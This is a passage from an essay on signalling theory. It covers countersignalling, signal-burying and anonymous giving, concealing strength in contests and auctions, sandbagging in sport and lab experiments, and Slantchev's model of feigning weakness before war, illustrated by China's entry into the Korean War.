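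Only 58% of the inspections led to a posted grade, and 49% of the restaurants that declined would have received an A. Restaurants with an A posted more often than those with a B, who posted more often than those with a C or D, as one would expect if the worst were hiding. Within the A grade, however, the better restaurants (those with fewer minor violations, better past inspections and better customer reviews on Yelp) posted less often. Among the B restaurants, the better ones posted more often.

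Bederson and colleagues checked other explanations, including inattentive customers, competition and managers' uncertainty about their grade. Some of these explained part of the variation, but the reversal among A restaurants remained, and the researchers concluded that the best restaurants were countersignalling. The pattern fits that account well, since a restaurant with excellent reviews has another way to show its quality, but it doesn't show that diners thought more of a restaurant for declining a grade. Managers also had to decide before the inspection, so those who declined a grade had not yet seen it.

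### Burying a signal

A person who countersignals saves the cost of the signal, whereas an anonymous donor pays the full cost and then hides the signal. Seventeen anonymous gifts made in the United States in 2017 were each worth more than $10 million. Hoffman, Hilbe and Nowak (2018) devised the signal-burying game to explain such behaviour.

The game again has high, middle and low senders, but now there are two kinds of receiver. Strongly selective receivers want only high partners, while weakly selective ones also accept middle partners. Every sender wants a partner, and neither side can see the other's type. A sender can stay silent, send a clear signal that everyone sees, or send a buried signal that a receiver may miss. If she misses it, the sender appears to have stayed silent. If she notices it, she also knows that the sender tried to hide it. A sender gives up as much to send a buried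 signal as a clear one, and low types would have to give up too much to send either.

In the burying equilibrium, high types bury their signal and middle types send a clear one. Strongly selective receivers accept only senders whose buried signal they notice. Weakly selective receivers accept anyone whose signal they see. Let *q*ₛ and *q*_w be the shares of strongly and weakly selective receivers. Let *a*ₕₛ and *a*ₕ_w be what a high sender gains from a partner of each kind, and *r*ₕ the chance that a receiver notices her buried signal. A clear signal wins her only the weakly selective receivers, so she prefers to bury it if

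*r*ₕ(*q*ₛ*a*ₕₛ + *q*_w*a*ₕ_w) ≥ *q*_w*a*ₕ_w.

The reverse must hold for a middle sender, given his own gains and chance of being noticed. Both types must also gain enough to cover the cost of the signal.

Suppose half the receivers are strongly selective and half are weakly selective. A high sender gains 3 from a strongly selective partner and 1 from a weakly selective one, and receivers notice half of her buried signals. A middle sender gains 1 from either kind of partner, and receivers notice 40% of his buried signals.

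- The high sender gets 0.5 × (1.5 + 0.5) = 1 by burying her signal and 0.5 by sending it clearly, so she buries it.
- The middle sender would get 0.4 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.4 by burying his signal and gets 0.5 by sending it clearly, so he does not bury it.

The high sender will signal even if doing so lowers her payoff by up to 1, and the middle sender will if it lowers his by up to 0.5. A sender who buries the signal also loses weakly selective receivers who would have accepted a clear one. The high sender loses 0.25 this way but gains 0.75 from strongly selective receivers. The middle sender would lose 0.3 and gain only 0.2, and this net loss of 0.1 is enough to keep burying an honest sign of a high sender.

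The types differ in two ways in this example, but one difference can be enough to separate them. The high sender would bury her signal if receivers noticed at least a quarter of buried signals, whereas the middle sender would do so only if they noticed at least half. If receivers noticed 40% of both senders' buried signals, the two would still separate, because the high sender values strongly selective partners more. If she valued both kinds of partner equally, as he does, they would separate only if her buried signal had at least a 50% chance of being noticed and his had a lower chance.

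Hoffman and colleagues apply both possibilities to anonymous gifts. The donor's friends and the charity's staff often learn who gave the money, so the signal may reach the people she cares about. Those who learn of it can also infer that she wasn't giving to impress the general public. Similarly, a rich man who doesn't mention his money on a first date may expect the woman to find out later, or may not want a partner who cares mainly about money.

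Hoffman and colleagues also simulated populations in which, at the start, senders sent no signals and receivers rejected everyone. Burying evolved where high types strongly preferred selective receivers and those receivers strongly disliked middle types. If selective receivers didn't much mind middle types, high and middle types usually both ended up sending clear signals. When senders could choose how deeply to bury a signal, high types buried it only as deeply as needed to deter middle types from copying them. The simulations show that modesty could arise this way, but the applications to donors and dating are untested interpretations.

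### When everyone is modest

Middle types boast in the burying equilibrium, but in many communities hardly anyone lists their achievements to a new acquaintance. In *Universal modesty in signal-burying games*, Quillien (2019) found a second equilibrium of the same game, in which everyone who signals buries the signal.

In one population from his simulations, 30% of senders are high types, 40% are middle types and 30% are low types. Receivers notice 80% of the buried signals from high types and 40% of those from middle types. Of the receivers, 30% are weakly selective. A strongly selective receiver gains 1 from a high partner and loses 1 from any other.

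If all the high and middle senders bury their signals, receivers will notice 24 high types and 16 middle ones, so a strongly selective receiver gains on average by accepting buried signals. If both types sent clear signals, she would lose on average by accepting them, because they would come from 30 high types and 40 middle ones. Even middle senders therefore have a reason to bury their signals, since the 40% of receivers who notice a buried signal all accept the sender, while only the 30% who are weakly selective would accept him if he sent a clear one.

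High and middle types both bury their signals here, so this isn't costly signalling in Spence's sense. Receivers learn something only because they are more likely to notice a buried signal from a high type. Quillien compares the middle senders to small toads, which croak even though the pitch gives away their size, because a silent toad would seem smaller still. Similarly, someone with little talent for subtle jokes or learned references may still do better not to keep mentioning his degree, because doing so would be admitting that he couldn't show his intelligence any other way.

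This equilibrium is not evolutionarily stable in the strict sense. Since nobody sends clear signals, selective receivers who would accept them do as well as the others and can become common by chance. Senders then start sending clear signals, and selection disfavors those receivers until modesty returns. In the simulations where the equilibrium could exist, an average of 93% of high types and 87% of middle types buried their signals over the last 1,000 generations. If senders who try to be subtle sometimes send a clear signal by mistake, universal modesty becomes fully stable.

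### Senders who cannot afford modesty

In all of these models, a high type who keeps quiet either expects receivers to learn her quality some other way or cares little about those who won't. Receivers might learn it from a reference, a test, a friend's recommendation or a leak. An underrated sender often has no such source to rely on. She may have few contacts, a short record or a former boss whom nobody will call.

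Suppose a high applicant in the interview example has worked abroad, and her reference is as likely to be bad as good. She is still worth 900, but if such cases are rare, the employer will judge her by the same rules as everyone else. If she stays silent about her grades, she will get 650 on average, as a middle applicant would, so she should mention them and accept 700, even though other high applicants with better connections get 900 by staying silent.

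Low expectations have a similar effect. In the certificate example, suppose diners know that good restaurants are rare in a district, so that the density of quality falls steadily from 2 at the bottom of the scale to 0 at the top. A favourable report raises a diner's estimate only to 1/2, and an unfavourable one lowers it to 1/4. A silent restaurant of quality 0.4 can therefore expect an estimate of 0.35. If it posts its certificate, it gets at least 0.4, even from the most suspicious diner. Harbaugh and To showed that when expectations are low enough, everyone with good news discloses it in every equilibrium. They also predicted that women and younger economists would use titles more, because fewer of them were on the faculty. An earlier version of their study found this pattern.

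A sender who needs every partner she can get also risks too much by burying her signals. The high sender in the burying example gained three times as much from a selective partner as from an unselective one. If she were short of offers and valued both equally, she would lose by burying her signal unless receivers noticed at least half of such signals. Feltovich and colleagues cite a 1991 model by Teoh and Hwang in which good firms hold back favourable news because it will come out later anyway. These firms look worse in the meantime, and a firm under immediate pressure to prove itself may not survive that.

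A party with a hidden advantage and a poor reputation should usually show that advantage to a judge, even if its eagerness makes it look worse than it is. It can avoid that impression if someone else reports the advantage. Harbaugh and To make the same argument for compulsory disclosure, since a restaurant that has to post its grade doesn't look anxious when it does.

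## Hiding strength from a rival in a contest

A party with a little-known strength should usually show it to a judge, who will then give the party more. A rival who learns of the strength may compete harder or ease off, depending on how the two sides compare. Denter and colleagues modeled a newcomer of unknown talent facing a well-known incumbent, and worked out when to expect each response.

### The lottery contest

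Two players compete for a prize worth 1. Each chooses an effort *x*, which costs *c* per unit, and *c* is lower for abler players. Player *i* wins with probability *x*ᵢ/(*x*ᵢ + *x*ⱼ). Economists call this a lottery contest, since each unit of effort works like a raffle ticket. The player who tries harder is more likely to win but can still lose.

Suppose that the incumbent (I) and the newcomer (N) know each other's costs. A little more effort raises the incumbent's chance of winning at the rate *x*_N/(*x*_I + *x*_N)², and she keeps adding effort until this rate falls to *c*_I. For the same reason, *x*_I/(*x*_I + *x*_N)² equals *c*_N. Adding the two equations gives a total effort of 1/(*c*_I + *c*_N), and substituting this back gives

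*x*_I = *c*_N / (*c*_I + *c*_N)².

As *c*_N rises, this expression increases until *c*_N equals *c*_I and then decreases, which is why the incumbent tries hardest against an equal.

If she exerts effort *x*_I, the newcomer's best reply earns him (1 − √(*c*_N*x*_I))², which falls as *x*_I rises. He therefore wants her to believe he is whichever type she would try least hard against.

### The threshold for showing strength

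Let a strong newcomer have a cost of *c*_L = 1 and a weak one a cost of *c*_H = 2. The incumbent's effort depends on her own cost and on whether she thinks the newcomer is strong or weak.

| Incumbent's cost | Effort against a strong newcomer | Effort against a weak newcomer | How both types want to appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.207 | 0.195 | Weak |
| 1.8 | 0.128 | 0.139 | Strong |

The incumbent tries equally hard against both types when *c*_L/(*c*_I + *c*_L)² = *c*_H/(*c*_I + *c*_H)², which simplifies to *c*_I = √(*c*_L*c*_H), or about 1.41 here. A strong newcomer wants her to know his type only if he is ahead of her by a larger factor than a weak newcomer is behind her. When her cost is 1.2, the strong newcomer is ahead by a factor of 1.2 and the weak one is behind by a factor of 1.67, so the strong one would rather seem weak.

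Before the contest, the newcomer can put on a display, such as an impressive presentation to colleagues, that doesn't directly improve his chances of winning. Each unit of display reduces his payoff by *c*_N, so the same display reduces the weak type's payoff by twice as much as the strong type's.

When the incumbent's cost is 1.8, a strong newcomer earns 0.413 if the incumbent knows he is strong and 0.394 if she thinks he is weak, so he would make a display of up to 0.019 units to show his strength. A weak newcomer would gain slightly more by passing for strong, 0.021, but his cost per unit is twice as high, so he would display at most 0.010 units. Displays between these two amounts separate the types, as education did in Spence's market, and the intuitive criterion selects the smallest.

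When the incumbent's cost is 1.2, the weak newcomer would gain 0.013 if she knew he was weak instead of thinking him strong, so he would display up to 0.0065 units to prove it. But the strong newcomer would gain 0.014 by passing for weak, and at his lower cost he would display up to 0.014 units. He would copy any display the weak newcomer was willing to make, so no display can prove weakness, and neither type makes one.

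The strong newcomer therefore reveals his strength only if *c*_I is at least √(*c*_L*c*_H), and otherwise hides it. With two types, this threshold does not depend on how likely each type is.

To prove his weakness, a weak newcomer would need evidence that a strong one could not produce, such as a reliable medical report. With such evidence available, the unravelling argument would apply, starting with the weak. They would show their reports, and the incumbent would conclude that any newcomer who didn't show one was strong.

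In the swim meet described earlier, Mark Spitz keeps his name secret because he is no longer far enough ahead of the high-school swimmers. Denter and colleagues add that Michael Phelps, entering in his place, should leak his own name. The others would see that they had little chance and would prepare less, so he could win with less effort.

Denter and colleagues say that displays of strength benefit both contestants, but the newcomer's gain can be tiny. If strong and weak newcomers are equally common and the incumbent's cost is 1.8, a strong newcomer earns 0.4030 after subtracting the cost of his display, compared with 0.4022 if displays were impossible. If nine newcomers in ten were strong, he would earn 0.411 without displays, so he would be better off if nobody could use them. As in Spence's market, he bears the cost of a display to avoid being mistaken for one of a few weak competitors.

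### An underdog with a hidden strength

The same model covers a newcomer who has a hidden strength but is still weaker than the incumbent. Suppose the incumbent's cost is 1 and most newcomers have a cost of 2, but one in five has a hidden strength that reduces it to 1.2.

If the incumbent knew about the newcomer's strength, she would exert an effort of 0.248. He would win 45% of the time, and his payoff, net of effort, would be 0.207. If he hid it, she would exert 0.226, he would win 48% of the time, and his payoff would be 0.230. Secrecy raises his payoff by about a ninth. If four newcomers in five had the strength, she would already allow for it, and his payoff from hiding it would be only 0.213.

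In this model, an underdog should always hide a strength that would still leave him behind. If both types of newcomer have higher costs than the incumbent, √(*c*_L*c*_H) must also be higher than her cost. If her cost is 1 and she thinks he is half as able as she is, his strength is worth showing only if it reduces his cost to 0.5, making him twice as able as she is.

This result assumes that the two sides have to compete and can spend as much as they like. It may not hold if they can bargain before a war or if each has a fixed budget.

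### Why the incumbent may not want to know

When the incumbent's cost is below the threshold, she does better if she doesn't know the newcomer's type.

To see why, suppose she could commit to an effort before the newcomer chose his. Against an abler newcomer she would choose a low effort, because he would respond by trying less himself. Against a weaker one she would choose a high effort to discourage him. The table compares these ideal efforts with the effort she actually makes when the two types are equally common.

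| Incumbent's cost | Newcomer | Effort if she knows his type | Effort if she doesn't | Effort she would commit to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Strong | 0.207 | 0.200 | 0.174 |
| 1.2 | Weak | 0.195 | 0.200 | 0.347 |
| 1.8 | Strong | 0.128 | 0.134 | 0.077 |
| 1.8 | Weak | 0.139 | 0.134 | 0.154 |

When her cost is 1.2, her effort is closer to the ideal against both types if she doesn't know which one she faces, but when her cost is 1.8, it is closer if she does know. She therefore wants to know the newcomer's type exactly when the strong newcomer wants to reveal it, though knowing changes her average payoff by only less than 1% in either case.

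Showing off reduces total effort, which is bad for an employer who wants both contestants to work hard. Denter and colleagues suggest this may explain norms against it, such as the English-speaking world's "tall poppy" insults and Scandinavia's Law of Jante. But showing off also makes the abler contestant more likely to win, so a firm looking for exceptional people may prefer to allow it. With an incumbent cost of 1.8 and equally common types, showing off lowers average total effort only from 0.312 to 0.310 and raises a strong newcomer's chance of winning from 63% to 64%. Effects this small seem a weak basis for a social norm, though they could be larger where abilities differ more.

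### More than two types

With more types, how common each one is matters, because the average strength of the newcomers who conceal theirs affects the incumbent's effort. Denter and colleagues show that newcomers with costs below some cut-off reveal their strength and the rest conceal it. The cut-off is always between *c*_I²/*c*_H and *c*_I, so no newcomer weaker than the incumbent reveals their strength.

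Suppose newcomers' costs are spread evenly between 1 and 2. If the incumbent's cost is below about 1.28, no newcomer shows its strength. If it is 1.4, only newcomers with costs below about 1.15 do. If it is 1.8, newcomers with costs below about 1.7 do, because an incumbent that weak would not fight much harder against an equal than against the weakest newcomers.

In all these cases, the display does not help anyone win the contest. If part of the display effort also counts towards winning, a strong newcomer has another reason to show off, since an early lead discourages the incumbent whatever she believes about his ability. With two types, Denter and colleagues found that their results still hold as long as less than two-thirds of the display counts towards winning.

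### Contests without luck

In a lottery contest, every newcomer wants the same reputation. This changes in an all-pay contest, where the player who exerts more effort always wins and both bear the cost of their efforts. *Signaling in dynamic contests with heterogeneous rivals* (Catepillán, Figueroa and Lemus, 2025) studies a challenger in such contests. With costs of 1 for a strong player and 2 for a weak one, the challenger's expected payoff depends on *p*, the incumbent's estimate of the probability that the challenger is strong.

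| | Strong incumbent | Weak incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| Strong challenger | (1 − *p*)/2 | 1/2 |
| Weak challenger | 0 | *p*/2 |

A strong challenger wants a strong incumbent to think he is weak. If she is sure he is weak, she never exerts more than 0.5 units of effort, because for a weak player any more would outweigh the value of the prize. He can then exert slightly more than 0.5 and win for certain, with a net gain of about half the prize's value. If she knows he is strong, their combined effort uses up the whole value of the prize on average. A weak challenger wants a weak incumbent to think he is strong, so that she gives up more easily.

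Catepillán and colleagues connect this with Sun Tzu's advice to appear weak when strong and strong when weak. In their model, however, each half applies only against a certain kind of opponent. For example, a strong challenger gains nothing by seeming weak to a weak incumbent. The stakes are also much higher than in the lottery contest, because luck plays no part and a small lead in effort decides who wins.

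*Two-Stage Contests with Private Information* reports that players who compete twice face the same opposing incentives, with low-ability players wanting to seem strong and high-ability players wanting to seem weak. In the unique symmetric equilibrium, some types produce the same output in the first stage, so the first result reveals only part of what each player knows. Higher output never lowers a player's reputation for ability.

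### Facing two rivals in turn

A challenger may have to lose a contest to hide his strength. Catepillán and colleagues consider a challenger who faces two incumbents in turn, such as a start-up entering two markets. The second incumbent sees only whether the challenger won the first contest.

Suppose he and the second incumbent are both strong. If he wins the first contest, she will think he has a 70% chance of being strong, and if he loses, a 30% chance. By the table above, he can expect 0.15 from the second contest after a win and 0.35 after a loss. Winning the first prize is then worth 1 + 0.15 − 0.35 = 0.8 to him instead of 1, so he competes as if his effort cost 1.25 per unit. This sandbagging lowers his chance of winning the first prize.

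The first incumbent knows that the challenger has an incentive to hold back. If she is weak, his restraint improves her chance of winning, so she tries harder. Catepillán and colleagues show that he then loses more in the first contest than he gains in the second. He would prefer to face both incumbents at once, so that neither could learn from the other's result. If both incumbents are strong, the first responds to his restraint by trying less hard, and he may do better to face them one after the other.

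A challenger who must face a weak and a strong incumbent in turn could reveal his strength by the order he chooses. Catepillán and colleagues prove that strong and weak challengers never separate by choosing different orders. If the incumbents think he is probably weak, both types start with the weak incumbent, because beating her reveals little about his strength and losing to her makes the strong incumbent try less hard. If they think he is probably strong, both types start with the strong incumbent when the two abilities are close. When the abilities are far apart, both start with the weak incumbent, because a strong challenger would give up too much by pretending to be weak.

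### Bluffing and sandbagging in auctions

A high opening bid in an auction can scare a rival off, but it can also make her bid more if she stays in. In *Costly Signalling in Auctions*, Hörner and Sahuguet (2007) analysed how bidders handle this trade-off in a two-round auction where both sides pay everything they bid. The first bidder opens with either 0 or 0.1. If he opens with 0.1, the second bidder must match it or quit. Unless she quits, both then submit a final sealed bid.

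In their example, the item is worth 0.25, 0.5 or 1 to the first bidder, and only he knows which. It is worth 0.6 or 1.5 to the second bidder, with equal probability. In equilibrium, 100 first bidders would on average open like this:

| Value to the first bidder | Number of bidders | Open with 0 | Open with 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 80 | 10 | 70 |

The middling bidders are bluffing. The second bidder quits 40% of the time after an opening bid of 0.1, so a bluff earns 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.1 on average. If she matches the bid, the bluffer gives up.

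One in eight of the strongest bidders sandbags by opening with 0. The second bidder then thinks the first is as likely to have the lowest value as the highest, and neither bids more than 0.7 in the final round. The sandbagger can therefore win for certain by bidding 0.7, which leaves him 0.3. If he opens with 0.1 instead, he wins at once 40% of the time, but otherwise he needs a further bid of 1 to be sure of winning. Opening with 0.1 also earns him 0.3 on average, so he is willing to do either.

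The strongest bidders can't all open high. If they did, a bid of 0 would show that the first bidder was weak, and his rival would bid very little against him. A strong bidder could then open with 0 and win cheaply. When one in eight strong bidders opens with 0, the rival bids enough against that opening to make both openings equally profitable for a strong bidder. In another equilibrium of the same auction, everyone opens with 0, and a strong bidder earns only 0.135. The seller receives 0.62 on average when bidders bluff and sandbag, instead of 0.71, mainly because a successful bluff can give the item to the bidder who values it less.

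Hörner and Sahuguet show that bluffing and sandbagging occur when the high opening bid is small. When it is larger, only bidders with high enough values make it, and their rivals always quit. When it is larger still, nobody makes it.

Sandbagging also requires that the rival's bid depend on how strong she thinks her opponent is. It doesn't work in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the losing bid, because her best bid is whatever the item is worth to her, regardless of whom she faces. It also doesn't work if she always bids last, because she can then see exactly how much she needs to bid to win.

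A poker player hides a strong hand so that his opponent will put more money in, while a bidder hides a high value so that his rival will bid less. The bidder wants his rival to misjudge his strength, unlike the countersignalling applicant in the job interview, who keeps quiet about her grades but still wants the employer to recognise how good she is.

### Evidence from the laboratory

In *Self-Confidence and Strategic Behavior* (2013), Charness, Rustichini and van de Ven tested whether people understate their ability when doing so benefits them. Their 464 participants in Amsterdam, mostly students, had eight minutes to solve 15 puzzles from an intelligence test. They then stated how likely they thought they were to have scored in the top half of a group of four, under a payment rule that rewarded honest answers.

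Half the participants were senders and half were receivers. In some versions, the receiver saw the sender's stated confidence and could either enter a tournament, which the higher scorer would win, or take a fixed sum. The payments in two of these versions gave senders opposite incentives:

- In the deterrence version, the sender got €10 if the receiver stayed out. If the receiver entered, the sender got €10 for winning and nothing for losing.
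- In the "hustler" version, the sender got €10 if the receiver stayed out, but €25 for winning and €15 for losing if the receiver entered.

When nobody else would see their answers, men stated an average confidence of 65% and women about 61%. In the deterrence version, where senders gained by scaring the receiver off, men stated 73%, but women did not exaggerate. In the hustler version, where senders gained by luring the receiver in, men stated 53% and women about 51%. After adjusting for test scores and other differences, Charness and colleagues estimated that senders of both sexes understated their confidence by about 15 percentage points in the hustler version. Without the adjustment, the women's drop was not statistically significant at the 5% level (*p* = 0.075).

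Understatement was a sensible strategy because receivers responded to how confident the sender claimed to be. In the hustler version, 28 of the 32 receivers whose own confidence matched or exceeded the sender's claim entered the tournament, compared with only 5 of the 16 who were less confident.

Surprisingly, senders did not understate their confidence more. Understating it by 15 points reduced a sender's expected payment for accuracy by only about €0.22, while luring the receiver in was worth at least €5. Charness and colleagues think that people are less used to situations where looking weak helps. They also found that male receivers in the deterrence version exaggerated their confidence even though no one would see it, which suggests that looking strong in a competition can be a habit.

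*Strategic Competition and Self-Confidence* reports a later experiment on bluffing, in which overconfidence persisted when players could deter competitors by overstating their ability and disappeared when they could not. Players who won because nobody challenged them became more confident, as if they had beaten an opponent.

The hustler experiment resembles a situation in which a pool player loses a few games to attract a bet. It doesn't test the lottery contest's main prediction, that a rival tries less when the gap in ability looks larger. The participants had finished the puzzles before anyone stated their confidence, so a receiver who underestimated the sender could no longer try less. A closer test would let players hide or reveal their ability before an effort task and then measure how hard their rivals worked.

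### Sandbagging in sport

Competitors also hold back to get easier opponents, and this can work even if everyone knows how good they are. At the 2012 Olympics, two badminton teams both tried to lose their group match against each other because the loser would face a weaker team in the next round. *The Swiss Gambit* (2023) describes a similar incentive in chess tournaments that use the Swiss system, which pairs players with similar scores in each round. A player who draws or loses an early game meets weaker opponents afterwards and may finish higher than if he had won.

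Kräkel (2014), in *Sandbagging*, modelled strong players who hold back in the first of two rounds to avoid meeting other strong players in the second. Under some conditions, they face a coordination problem like the battle of the sexes, a game in which both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. The benefit of holding back comes from the rules for pairing players, so such cases are poor evidence that hiding strength makes a rival relax.

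In golf, weaker players receive an allowance of strokes, called a handicap, so that they can compete with better ones. A golfer can get a larger allowance by making himself look worse than he is. *Sandbagging* (2014), a study of more than 2,400 recreational golfers, found that the vast majority said they would not inflate their handicaps, even where others did it and nobody would catch them. Those who were willing to inflate theirs were more likely to think the practice was common. Golfers who cheat have a reason to deny it, so these answers are weak evidence of how often it happens.

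## Feigning weakness, or accepting a handicap, before a war

A newcomer in a contest has to compete whatever his rival believes about him, but states can usually bargain before they fight. This gives a strong state a reason to show its strength, because a rival who expects to lose a war will concede more to avoid one. But if the talks fail, the strong state would rather fight an enemy who has underestimated it. Slantchev (2010) modelled this dilemma in *Feigning Weakness*, using China's entry into the Korean War as his example.

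### The hidden army in Korea

By late September 1950, United Nations forces under American command had broken the North Korean army. The United States had to decide whether to pursue it across the 38th parallel, which had divided North from South Korea. American officials thought China was unlikely to intervene, partly because it had made few visible preparations. China had not sent many troops across the Yalu River into Korea, prepared Beijing for air raids or mobilised its economy. It had also let the best military moment to intervene pass, just after the American landing at Inchon in mid-September.

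In late November, American commanders still estimated that no more than about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced over 440,000 UN troops. On 24 November General Douglas MacArthur launched an offensive that he expected to end the war by Christmas. China had moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea, and their counterattack shattered the offensive. The soldiers had marched over mountain roads and hidden themselves, their animals and their equipment by day. If an aircraft appeared while a unit was marching in daylight, every man had to stand still, and officers could shoot anyone who moved.

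The economist Thomas Schelling found this secrecy hard to explain, because a hidden army could not deter anyone. If China wanted to keep UN forces away from its border, he wrote in 1966, entering early and openly might have persuaded them to stop near Pyongyang, the North Korean capital. Slantchev's answer is based on China's inferiority in the air. If the Americans had seen the troops coming, they might have bombed them before the fighting began, or sent more forces of their own. Showing its army would have improved China's chance of avoiding a war but reduced its chance of winning one.

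### A demand, a refusal and a decision to arm

In the model, a claimant (he) and an opponent (she) dispute something worth 1. The claimant knows whether he is strong or weak, and demands a share. If she accepts, the game ends. If she refuses, she can pay to arm herself before they fight. The winner takes everything, and both sides bear the costs of fighting.

Suppose that the claimant's chances of winning are as follows.

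| | Opponent unarmed | Opponent armed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak claimant | 40% | 35% |
| Strong claimant | 80% | 60% |

Arming improves her chances by *b*_w = 0.05 against a weak claimant and by *b*_s = 0.20 against a strong one. If it costs her *k* = 0.1, it is worth doing only against a strong claimant. When she thinks that he is strong with probability *q*, arming gains her *q**b*_s + (1 − *q*)*b*_w on average. This exceeds the cost if *q* is greater than

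*q*_a = (*k* − *b*_w) / (*b*_s − *b*_w),

which is 0.05 / 0.15, or one-third.

Suppose war takes a further 0.1 from each side, and strong and weak claimants are equally common. How much she will concede depends on what she expects from fighting.

- If she is sure that he is strong, she would arm, win 40% of the time and pay 0.2 in all. That leaves her 0.2, so she will concede up to 0.8.
- If she thinks he has a one-third chance of being strong, fighting is worth 0.367 to her whether she arms or not, so she will concede up to 0.633.
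- If she is sure that he is weak, fighting unarmed is worth 0.5 to her, and she will concede only 0.5.

In Slantchev's equilibrium, weak claimants always demand 0.633. Strong claimants demand 0.8 half the time and otherwise feign weakness by demanding 0.633. So of 100 claimants, 50 weak and 25 strong ones make the lower demand. One-third of this group is strong, which is the largest share the opponent will tolerate without arming. The opponent accepts the lower demand, but refuses the higher one with probability 0.556 and arms when she refuses.

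A strong claimant who demands 0.8 gets it 44% of the time. The rest of the time he fights an armed opponent, which is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to him. His average is 0.633, the same as he would get peacefully from the lower demand, so he is willing to make either. A weak claimant would average only 0.49 by demanding 0.8, because war against an armed opponent is worth 0.25 to him. The risk of war keeps him from bluffing, much as the cost of education keeps less able workers from bluffing in Spence's market.

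### Why a better surprise makes feints rarer

The share of strong claimants who feign weakness is

(1 − *p*)*q*_a / (*p*(1 − *q*_a)),

where *p* is the opponent's initial estimate that the claimant is strong. This share depends on how much suspicion she will tolerate before she arms, and so on her own gains and costs.

Suppose that a strong claimant would beat an unarmed opponent 90% of the time instead of 80%. He would gain more by deceiving her but would do it less often, because arming would now improve her chances against him by 30 percentage points, and she would arm once she thought he had a one-fifth chance of being strong. Only a quarter of strong claimants could then feign weakness without prompting her to arm, and the lower demand would fall from 0.633 to 0.6.

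Other changes make feigning more common. If the strong claimant's chance against an *armed* opponent rises from 60% to 62%, arming helps the opponent less, and the share of strong claimants who feign rises from 50% to 62.5%. If instead arming costs the opponent 0.12 rather than 0.1, the share rises from 50% to 87.5%. But if arming cost more than 0.2, the opponent would never arm, and a strong claimant would have no reason to seem weak.

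Slantchev writes that strong claimants feign weakness more often when the opponent is more pessimistic, but his formula implies the opposite if pessimism means a higher *p*. With *p* at 0.8 instead of 0.5, only one strong claimant in eight feigns weakness. With *p* below one-third, the opponent would not arm even if every strong claimant feigned weakness. As in the lottery contest, strength is easiest to hide when few people in the same position have it.

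### A feint that ends in war

The opponent in this example always accepts the lower demand, so a strong claimant who feigns weakness settles for less and never gets to surprise her. The model can explain a surprise attack like the one in Korea only if the lower demand is worth no more to a strong claimant than a war against an armed opponent. He will then make that demand only if she might refuse it. Slantchev describes this as luring the opponent into war.

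A claimant can do this even if he is no stronger than his opponent. Suppose that a weak claimant wins 10% of the time against an unarmed opponent and 5% against an armed one, and that a strong claimant wins 50% and 30%. Arming still costs 0.1, but war costs each side only 0.02, because both care a lot about what is in dispute. She again arms if the chance that he is strong is above one-third, and half the strong claimants feign weakness. The lower demand is now 0.253. A strong claimant could get 0.28 by fighting an armed opponent, so he wouldn't make this demand if she were certain to accept it.

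In one equilibrium she refuses the lower demand 20% of the time and the higher demand, 0.42, 87% of the time. When she refuses a strong claimant's lower demand, he fights her while she is unarmed and nets 0.48, more than he would have got if she had accepted the higher demand. Of every 15 wars she enters unarmed, 10 are against weak claimants and 5 against strong ones. She does badly against the strong ones, but arming for all 15 wars would not leave her better off on average.

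Feigning weakness also deprives the claimant of information. An opponent who takes big risks in a crisis normally seems to have good reason for confidence. But a claimant who has tried to make her overconfident can't draw that conclusion, so he may ignore a real sign of strength. Each side may then go to war thinking that the other has misjudged its chances.

Slantchev's 2009 manuscript of *Feigning Weakness* includes a second version in which the war is a lottery contest. Strong claimants still want to seem weak, provided the opponent is able enough, and the threshold is the same one that Denter and colleagues found for contests. But in this version they never lure the opponent into war. The lower demand has to be safe, because weak claimants would not accept the risk that strong ones need. Slantchev suspects that this is a quirk of the contest formula, but the part of his theory that best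 fits Korea still depends on how he models war.

### Outcomes without feints

The feint is one of several possible equilibria. Slantchev also discusses separating equilibria and equilibria in which weak claimants sometimes bluff. Which equilibria exist depends on the model's parameters. He favours the feint partly because claimants do better in it than in the separating equilibria.

By that standard, a peaceful pooling equilibrium is better still in the first example. Suppose every claimant demands 0.675. An opponent who thinks half of them are strong would net 0.325 by arming and fighting, the same amount she would keep by accepting. She therefore accepts, and refuses larger demands often enough that nobody makes them. Both types of claimant get 0.675 instead of 0.633, she does as well on average as she does when strong claimants feign weakness, and there is no war. The model therefore shows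 that feigning weakness can be rational, but not that states will do it.

In a manuscript, Slantchev argues that democracies may be at a disadvantage in crises. Open debate makes it hard for an elected leader to hide whether he is willing to fight, so the types separate. An unwilling leader then gets worse terms, and a willing one has to run a higher risk of war. The claim about unwilling leaders is convincing, because in the first example a claimant whom everyone knows to be weak gets 0.5 instead of 0.633. The claim about willing leaders is doubtful, because if open debate revealed a leader's type, the opponent would concede 0.8 to a willing leader without his having to prove it by risking war.

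The manuscript also applies the argument to secret defensive alliances. A public alliance may deter an attacker, but it also gives her time to arm or find allies. A state that keeps its alliance secret gives up the deterrence but, if attacked, fights with help that the attacker hasn't prepared for.

### What the Chinese leaders were trying to do

Slantchev's dilemma exists only for a state that would rather deter its enemy than fight. Historians disagree about whether China was in that position. Donggil Kim, in *China's Intervention in the Korean War Revisited* (2016), describes the main views. Allen Whiting argued in 1960 that China intervened reluctantly, in response to a threat to its border. Chen Jian argued in 1994 that Mao Zedong was also pursuing revolution across Asia. More recently, Shen Zhihua has argued that Mao wanted to secure Soviet protection and economic help.

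China faces the dilemma in Whiting's account but may not in Chen's, because Chen also holds that Mao hoped to drive the Americans off the peninsula. A government that wants a battle has little use for deterrence, so its secrecy needs no special explanation. Slantchev calls the assumption that China preferred to fight "highly dubious".

Kim's own account, based on Chinese and Russian archives, supports him on that point but causes other problems for the model. The claimant in the model knows his type from the start. According to Kim's *New insights into Mao's initial strategic consideration towards the Korean War intervention* (2016), Mao was eager to send troops in July and August, when North Korea was winning. After the Inchon landing he turned to peace talks, or to bluffing with troops stationed near the border. Then in October, as Kim tells it, the decision changed repeatedly:

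- On 2 October, Mao told Stalin through the Soviet ambassador that China would hold back its troops.
- In the early hours of 3 October, Premier Zhou Enlai warned the Indian ambassador that China would intervene if UN forces crossed the parallel.
- On 5 October, the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading committee, decided to intervene if the Soviet Union helped.
- On 12 October, Mao dropped the plan, because Stalin would not provide air cover for at least two months.
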